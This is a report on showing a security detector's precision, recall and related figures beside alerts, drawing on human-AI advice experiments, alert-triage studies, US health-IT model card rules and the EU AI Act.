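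Boyd and colleagues also found that participants agreed more with the more accurate AI, and concluded that people can sense how good an AI is without being told. Part of this difference would appear even if nobody paid attention to the AI. Without help, participants classified about 56% of faces correctly. If they had ignored the AI and made their mistakes independently of it, they would have agreed with a 90% accurate AI on 55% of faces and with a 60% accurate one on 51%, because the more accurate AI would match more of their correct answers. That accounts for about four percentage points of the observed difference of six or seven.

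### When the adviser is poor

Disclosure seems to help most when people would otherwise trust a bad system. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying, with advice from an AI. People with a poor AI adviser did worse than they would have alone, but recovered when the researchers disclosed how good it was. A good adviser improved people's judgements with or without disclosure.

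In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) report three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied how people decide whether to use AI systems that may be low quality, and concluded that even partial information about quality could improve their decisions.

An experiment in which people learn to disregard a poor adviser doesn't show that a precision figure would improve an analyst's decisions. If a lie detector is barely better than guessing, people should ignore it and use their own judgement. A login alert is usually wrong, but it is still strong evidence, so an analyst who treated it the same way would dismiss alerts worth opening.

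### Confidence in each prediction

Unlike an overall accuracy figure, a confidence score for each prediction could help people decide when to follow an AI's advice and when to reject it. He and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence score was high than when the score was low or missing. They also note that confidence scores haven't always made people's final decisions more accurate.

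This can happen even if people respond to the scores sensibly. If the AI is confident mainly in easy cases that people already get right, agreeing with it more often in those cases changes few of their answers. In difficult cases, people can tell from a low score that the AI may be wrong, but not what the correct answer is.

Uncalibrated scores can also change behaviour. According to Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, people did significantly better on questions with two possible answers when researchers exaggerated the confidence of the AI advising them. The AI was better than they were at these tasks, and they had used its advice too little when its stated confidence was more modest.

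The benefit depended on the advice usually being right. If the login detector displayed 90% on alerts with a 14% chance of being true, analysts might open more of them at first, but some might lock harmless users out of their accounts without checking. Analysts would also learn from their own verdicts that the scores were wrong. The speed-dating experiments suggest that stated figures lose much of their influence once people have seen how the system performs.

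Alarms with several levels are a simpler way to distinguish between cases. Each level roughly indicates how likely a real event is. Manzey and colleagues report that such alarms have significantly improved decisions when people had no other information to check. It is less clear how much they help an analyst who can look at the logs.

### Precision and recall in place of accuracy

Most of this research tells people a detector's accuracy, but an analyst who read the login detector's 99.99% accuracy as the probability that an alert is correct would believe almost every alert. In *How Good is 85%?*, Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015) asked people about precision and recall instead.

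Researchers surveyed 50 people about four imaginary systems. One monitored electricity use and another located colleagues at work. The other two were home alarms that detected a stranger; one texted the owner and the other called the police. Each description gave the system's results as counts, because earlier work suggested that people reason better with counts than with percentages. For example, one description said that the system correctly reported eight of ten uses of a clothes dryer and wrongly reported two others. Participants then rated whether they would find the system's accuracy acceptable.

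Yin and colleagues say that people tended to give recall more weight than precision, though the weight varied between applications. They compared two home alarms to test whether false alarms matter more when they are more disruptive, as a needless police visit would be. An F-beta score with a fixed beta can't reflect differences in how people weigh recall and precision across uses of the same detector.

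The survey measured whether people would accept a system, not how they would treat its alerts. Someone might prefer high recall when choosing a home alarm and still start ignoring its alerts after several false ones. Also, the lowest precision in the survey was 50%, well above the login detector's 14%.

### Security alerts with different precision

Layman and Roden tested whether a detector's precision affects how people triage its alerts, but they didn't tell participants the precision. They recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington through computing courses, mailing lists and the IT security office. The volunteers acted as junior analysts and reviewed "impossible travel" alerts, which flag an account that logs in from two places faster than anyone could travel between them. A virtual private network, a mobile phone or a cloud server could cause a false alert.

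Each alert listed the two cities, the numbers of successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider and the time between logins. A playbook gave typical travel times and advice on judging alerts. Participants decided whether to escalate each of 50 alerts and got no feedback. The false discovery rate was 50% for one group and 86%, the same as the login detector's, for the other. The researchers excluded one person who failed an attention check, leaving 51 participants.

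| | Half of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 26 |
| True and false alerts | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| True alerts escalated (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Precision of escalations (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Correct decisions (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time taken (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The group with more false alerts had much lower precision and took 40% longer. Layman and Roden suggest two possible reasons. These participants may have escalated extra alerts to avoid missing a threat, as one participant reported doing, or they may have seen too few true alerts to learn to recognize them.

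But the base rate alone can explain most of the drop in precision, just as it can for a detector, so the drop doesn't mean that people judged individual alerts worse. The averages in the table imply that the first group escalated about 28% of false alerts and the second about 23%. At its own error rates, the first group would have escalated five or six of the second group's seven true alerts and 12 of the 43 false ones. Its precision would have been about 31%, close to the second group's 33%.

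The extra time is harder to explain this way. Participants may have found the mostly false set more difficult, but the two groups also saw different alerts. The observed nine-point drop in the share of true alerts escalated was not statistically significant, though the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference. The data are compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a drop of about 20 points.

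People may miss more threats when threats are very rare. Layman and Roden describe a phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people got worse at detecting malicious emails as those emails became rarer. The effect appeared when 99% of the emails were harmless. In another experiment, Dutt and colleagues trained people on security alerts of which either 52% or 12% were real threats, then tested everyone on a set with 32%. Those who had trained with more threats caught more threats in the test and raised fewer false alarms. Experience with a detector might therefore affect how analysts judge its alerts even after its precision has changed.

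### An experiment with working analysts

None of these experiments gave professional security analysts a detector's precision or recall and recorded how they handled its alerts. The control-room research is the closest in method, because its participants saw all four outcome counts. But they were students responding to an alarm about every ten or twenty seconds, with no local knowledge to help them recognise a harmless cause. The speed-dating, loan and face studies reported overall accuracy to members of the public. Professional analysts might make better use of a precision figure, or they might ignore it because they trust their own experience more.

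Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of analysts the same queue of alerts and telling only one group that 14% of past alerts were true. If the group without the figure recognises 90% of true alerts, the experiment would need about 200 decisions on true alerts in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 80% in the other. At 14% precision, that means about 1,400 alerts per group, or nearly 120 hours of work at Erbacher's rate. Ten analysts in each group could finish in about a day and a half. The experiment would need somewhat more decisions if individual analysts differed a lot, because decisions by the same person aren't independent.

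They would also need to know which alerts were true, for example by planting attacks. If analysts marked a random 16 of the login detector's 116 alerts as true, the precision calculated from their verdicts would be correct, at 13.8%, but they would have recognised only about two of the 16 attacks.

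## What should be shown beside an alert, and in what form?

When an analyst opens a login alert, the one figure from the detector's past that they can use immediately is how many similar alerts turned out to be true. Recall, the false positive rate and F-beta mainly help people with other jobs, such as setting the threshold or looking for attacks that raised no alert. Existing documentation rarely distinguishes between these readers, and much of it omits the figure the analyst can use.

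### What existing tools and labels provide

Security teams already attach information to detection rules, but most of it is descriptive. Sigma, an open format for sharing rules, has a field for known causes of false positives and a severity level that runs from "informational" to "critical". The security company Elastic uses similar fields, adds a risk score from 0 to 100, and includes a guide to investigating the alert in many of its rules. Neither format has a standard field for measured precision or recall.

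Precision and recall are easier to find outside intrusion detection. The tool garak tests language models for weaknesses by sending them hostile prompts, and its detectors check the replies for problems such as help with a harmful request. Its *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how the developers measure those detectors. Google's guide to reliability alerts uses precision and recall to compare alert designs. In hospitals, the "Model Facts" label, which a team at Duke University proposed in 2020, summarises a predictive model for clinicians on one page.

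| Practice | What it gives | Reader | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma and Elastic rules | Severity and harmless causes, but no measured rates | Rule writers and analysts | In the rule; Elastic also shows severity on the alert |
| garak | Precision, recall and F1, with an interval for F1 | People testing language models | A data file in the software |
| Google's guide | Precision and recall as design criteria | Engineers | A handbook |
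| Model Facts | Base rate, ROC area, and precision and recall at set points | Clinicians | A separate label |

A note about harmless causes can help an analyst more than a percentage does, because it gives the analyst something specific to rule out. If a rule's note mentions backup scripts, the analyst can check the backup schedule. But the note doesn't show whether backup scripts cause one alert in 100 or nearly all of them.

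garak has the opposite problem, because its figures are precise but easy to misread. It ranks detectors by F1 and sorts them into five tiers, from "Excellent" (above 0.8) to "Critical" (0.2 or below). On this scale the login detector would be "Excellent" on the balanced test set, where its F1 was 0.89, and "Poor" in the field, where it was 0.24. The confidence interval doesn't warn of this. garak's developers calculate it by resampling the labelled replies 10,000 times, and they keep the proportion of bad replies the same each time.

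The data file contains the figures a reader needs to correct precision for the base rate, including "pass recall", the share of acceptable replies that the detector left alone. Pass recall equals one minus the false positive rate. In the documentation's sample entry, precision is 80%, recall is 90% and pass recall is 75%. With the same recall and pass recall, the detector's precision would be about 3.5% if only one reply in 100 were bad.

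### A US disclosure rule and its repeal

The United States requires developers of certified health software to disclose performance figures for their predictive tools, but the requirement ends on 28 December 2026. It comes from HTI-1, a rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the federal certification programme for electronic health record software. Since January 2025, developers have had to provide "source attributes" for each predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, that they supply with certified software. These attributes, often called a model card, cover the tool's purpose, funding, training data, known risks and performance.

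ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), the official guide to this part of HTI-1, includes the regulation's list of performance results. Developers had to describe a tool's "validity" and fairness in test data from the same source as its training data, in outside data and in the hospital's own data. The list doesn't specify precision, recall or any other measure of validity.

Developers could also mark the outside and local results as unavailable, so the only results they always had to provide were from data resembling the training data. Those results are usually the most flattering. A hospital considering the old Epic sepsis model would have learned more from Michigan's outside test, where the model had an ROC area of 0.63.

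ONC didn't prescribe a display format. The software had to give "a limited set of identified users" access to the information, and each organisation could choose them, so a nurse reading a sepsis alert might not have been included. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health technology association HIMSS, mentions direct display, drill-down and links as ways to deliver the information. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (late 2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers, "show me the source attributes!"

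A year later the agency proposed a new rule, HTI-5, to "fully remove" the model card requirements, as ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* puts it. California Department of Justice (2026) summarises the agency's four reasons and disputes each of them:

| ONC's reason | California's reply |
|---|---|
| Clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards, and no public evidence shows that anyone has opened one | Providers told the state they need clear information from vendors; if cards are hard to use, ONC should improve them |
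| The expected savings and benefits have not appeared | ONC offers no evidence beyond the lack of published research |
| Other companies selling health AI don't face the same requirement | Nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals use certified software, so its standards influence the whole market |
| Removing the requirement will encourage innovation | Transparency helps hospitals trust and adopt tools, and removal shifts work onto them |

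Healthcare Dive (2025) quotes another argument from the proposal, that no public evidence showed the cards had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data. That is a fair standard, but the requirement had been in force for less than a year, and a hospital that rejected a tool after reading its card would have had little reason to publish it.

California's evidence is not much better. The state cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important, but people can value transparency without reading model cards. The state's own inquiry, which began in 2022, found that many hospitals relied on vendors' assurances and had little insight into how the tools worked. This shows that hospitals needed information, but not that model cards supplied it.

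ONC released the final version of HTI-5 on 26 October 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that it removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria, compared with 34 in the proposal, and revises seven. The final rule removes the model card requirements. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, developers will no longer have to display source attributes, keep them up to date or follow the risk-management requirements for predictive tools. The rule takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the federal audit office.

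Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on health technology, accepts that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside but argues that clinicians were never the main readers. A hospital's procurement and safety teams could use a card to decide whether to buy a tool, and later to compare the vendor's promises with the results. The post recommends that hospitals now write the same disclosures into their contracts. Security teams could do the same by asking vendors for the four outcome counts and the rule for labelling alerts.

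I think the dispute is a good reason to keep the reference document separate from the alert. Nonalgorithmic counts 31 source attributes in HTI-1. A buyer may need all of them, but someone deciding whether to treat a patient or lock an account can't read 31 entries for every alert.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also requires performance figures, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 13, the instructions for such a system must state the accuracy users can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could affect it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and repeats that the instructions must state the metrics. Neither article specifically requires precision or recall, or a figure on each alert.

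The 2024 Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. An organisation that relies on either article should check which dates are in force.

Most intrusion detectors probably fall outside these duties. The high-risk list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but the Act's preamble says components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. So a security team that wants precision figures will usually have to ask the vendor or measure precision itself.

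### Counts or percentages?

The login detector's precision can appear as "13.8%" or as "16 of the last 116 alerts". Psychologists call the second form a natural frequency when its counts come from dividing one group of cases into smaller groups, as in the table of a million login sessions.

The best-known evidence for natural frequencies comes from Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995). Students had to work out, for example, the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer. They solved 16% of problems when the information came as probabilities and 46% when it came as natural frequencies, which are counts of cases. McDowell and Jacobs's *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (2017) combined 35 studies and found a smaller but still substantial improvement. Correct answers rose from about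 4% to 24%, so roughly three people in four were wrong even with natural frequencies.

Participants in these experiments had to calculate precision from a base rate, a recall and a false positive rate. An analyst reading an alert would see the precision already calculated, so the experiments don't show that "16 of 116" is clearer there than "14%". Percentages may even work better when people only need to read a figure. In a 2011 randomised trial by Woloshin and Schwartz, people understood the benefits and harms of treatments slightly better from percentages than from natural frequencies.

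The display should still give counts alongside percentages, because counts show the size of the sample. A detector with one true alert out of seven and one with 16 out of 116 both have a precision of about 14%, but the intervals are 3–51% and 9–21%. Percentages make it easier to compare detectors, since few people can tell at a glance whether 16 of 116 is better than 9 of 71.

Natural frequencies should help more when an analyst has to combine pieces of evidence. Suppose administrator accounts were involved in 12 of the 16 true alerts and 8 of the 100 false ones. The analyst can see from these counts that 12 of the 20 alerts involving administrator accounts were true. Given only percentages, the analyst would have to combine 13.8%, 75% and 8% using Bayes' theorem, which is the kind of problem the experiments tested.

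### A display for the login detector

A display based on one day's alerts from the login detector might contain:

| Beside the alert | |
|---|---|
| Past alerts | **16 of 116 checked alerts were real attacks (14%)** |
| Likely range | 9–21% |
| Period | 1 December 2026 |
| Detector | Version 4.2, threshold unchanged |
| Counted as real | An analyst confirmed that the session was malicious; benign triggers count as false |
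| Left unchecked | 0 of 116 |
| Common harmless cause | Backup scripts |

The period and version show an analyst whether the record predates a known change. After an update, the display should label older figures as belonging to the previous version.

The number left unchecked shows how much the figure depends on alerts that nobody examined. If the detector had raised 145 alerts and analysts had checked 116, the display would show "29 of 145" left unchecked. The share of true alerts among all 145 could then be anywhere from 11% to 31%, before allowing for chance. The "likely range" covers only chance, so it shouldn't be the only warning.

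When the team has enough past alerts of the same kind, the first line should use them. For an administrator alert, it would read "12 of 20 checked administrator alerts were real attacks (60%)", with a range of 39–78%. The team should choose the groups and a minimum size, perhaps 20 checked alerts, in advance, so that the display doesn't switch to a tiny group whose precision happens to look striking. For a rule with no verdicts, the display should show "No record yet" instead of 0%. Even a rule with no true alerts among its first five could have a long-run precision as high as 43%.

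Labels such as "Poor" or a red-to-green scale would be a mistake. A 14% chance of an intrusion may be well worth five minutes of checking on a payroll server but not on an empty test machine. The analyst can judge that from the percentage and the severity of the possible attack, but a label or colour would replace the analyst's judgement with that of someone who hadn't seen the alert.

### Where recall belongs

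Recall belongs on a separate coverage page, together with the method behind each estimate. An engineer can use that page to find gaps, and a manager can use it to decide whether the organisation needs another detector. For the login detector it might include:

| Evidence | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted attacks, November 2026 | Caught 48 of 60 (80%, range 68–88%) | Covers only the methods the team planted |
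| Attacks that came to light in other ways, past six months | 31 of 40 had raised an alert (78%, range 62–88%) | Excludes attacks nobody discovered |
| Random check of unflagged sessions | No attacks among 1,000 | Far too small to rule out many misses |

These results are invented. The team should not average them, because they cover different attacks and have different weaknesses. Showing recall for each attack method would be more useful than showing a single figure, since a detector might catch nearly every login from an unfamiliar device but miss most intruders who take over a machine already in use.

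An analyst needs to know the detector's recall when a search finds no alert, so the search results should link to the coverage page and show whether the detector was receiving the relevant logs.

Showing recall beside an alert could do harm, because an analyst in a hurry might read "80% recall" as an 80% chance of an attack. The analyst could misread accuracy (99.99%) and F2 (0.41) the same way, and neither would help with the decision. F-beta can stay in the engineers' notes comparing versions of the detector. I can't see a use for accuracy on any of these pages.

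### When the figure changes the verdicts

One objection to displaying precision is that a low figure may cause analysts to dismiss alerts too easily. If the system records those dismissals as false alerts, the figure falls further and encourages more dismissals.

An extreme case shows how fast this could happen. Suppose analysts open the displayed share of alerts at random and close the rest as false. With 13.8% on the screen, they open 16 of the day's 116 alerts and find an average of 2.2 of the 16 true ones. The next day's display therefore shows about 1.9%, and the day after that about 0.3%. Each time:

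next displayed figure = real precision × current displayed figure

The detector's real precision has been 13.8% throughout. Most people in the control-room experiments didn't respond this way when they could check alarms, but those with an extra task came closer to doing so. Analysts in a SOC with too many alerts might too.

The collapse in this example comes from counting unopened alerts as false. If analysts mark them as unchecked, the record for the day is about two true alerts out of 16 checked, which is close to the real precision. Alert software should therefore have separate options for "investigated and false" and "closed without investigation". Reports that count all closed alerts as false positives would still understate precision.

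Separate options are not enough if analysts choose which alerts to open. They will probably pick the most suspicious ones, so precision among the checked alerts will overstate the precision of all alerts. Some analysts will also glance at an alert, assume it is false and record it as investigated. The team can measure both problems by having a colleague re-check a random sample of closed alerts.

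Suppose the login detector raises 3,480 alerts in 30 days, of which 480 are true. Analysts give every alert a verdict but wrongly mark 120 of the true ones as false, so the display shows a precision of 10.3% (360 of 3,480). A colleague re-checks 300 of the 3,120 alerts marked false and finds that 12 are true, about as many as expected. At that rate, about 125 of the 3,120 are true, which raises the estimated precision to 13.9%. Allowing for chance in the sample, precision could be between 12.4% and 16.5%. The re-checks would take about 25 hours at Erbacher's rate. The correction assumes that the colleague's verdicts are right and that the 360 alerts marked true really were.

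The colleague should not see the original verdict or the displayed precision. If the precision figure influences the re-check, the new estimate will partly copy the old one. The analyst working through the queue, however, has good reason to start from that figure. The colleague also needs enough time to investigate properly, since they can't rely on how such alerts usually turn out.

The loop is more serious if the detector itself learns from the verdicts, as Chen and colleagues' triage system does. Wrong dismissals can then teach it to stop escalating similar alerts, which removes the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. For high-risk systems that continue to learn in use, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers to eliminate the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible.

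A high figure can distort verdicts in the other direction. Suppose 90 of every 100 alerts from a second detector are true, and analysts confirm half of its alerts without checking them. If five of the ten false alerts are in that half, the record will show 95 true alerts instead of 90, and the mistakes could lock five harmless users out of their accounts. The control-room participants likewise checked less when the alarm was highly precise.

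To counter this, the team should include confirmed alerts in the random re-checks. It can also require an analyst to record specific evidence, other than the detector's past precision, before disabling an account. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in Texas in which an AI approved 62% of requests for treatment and clinicians' review raised the share to 84%. If clinicians only added approvals, they reversed about 58% of the AI's decisions not to approve. If they had simply agreed with the AI, it would have appeared almost always right in the record.

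### What the display costs

If an analyst took ten seconds to read the information beside each of the 116 daily alerts, it would take about 19 minutes a day, enough time to check roughly four more alerts. A single line with the count, percentage and range might take two seconds per alert, or about four minutes a day. The other details can open on request, as long as that line shows a warning when the record is old or many alerts are unchecked.

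ONC's complaint that clinicians rarely open model cards suggests that analysts won't often open the details either. The version number can stay there, but a warning that changes how to read the figure should be visible without opening them. Analysts also don't need to see the same line on 50 alerts from one detector, so the queue could show it once for the group.

A detector's past precision may not be worth even two seconds of an analyst's time if it never affects a decision. A team that has time to open every alert, and opens them in order of arrival, gains little from knowing that 14% are true. It would gain more from ordering the queue by past precision and possible harm, which software can do without showing analysts any number.

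A team can test whether showing the figure helps by hiding it on a random tenth of alerts. For the login detector, that would be about 348 alerts a month, and verdicts on them would give a precision estimate that the figure hadn't influenced, with a range of about 11–18%. Comparing how often analysts recognise true alerts with and without the figure would take longer, because only about 48 of the hidden-figure alerts each month would be true. To have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference, the team would need roughly four months of alerts and blind re-checks to establish which were true. If the figure neither helps analysts recognise more attacks nor saves them time, the team can move it to the rule's own page.
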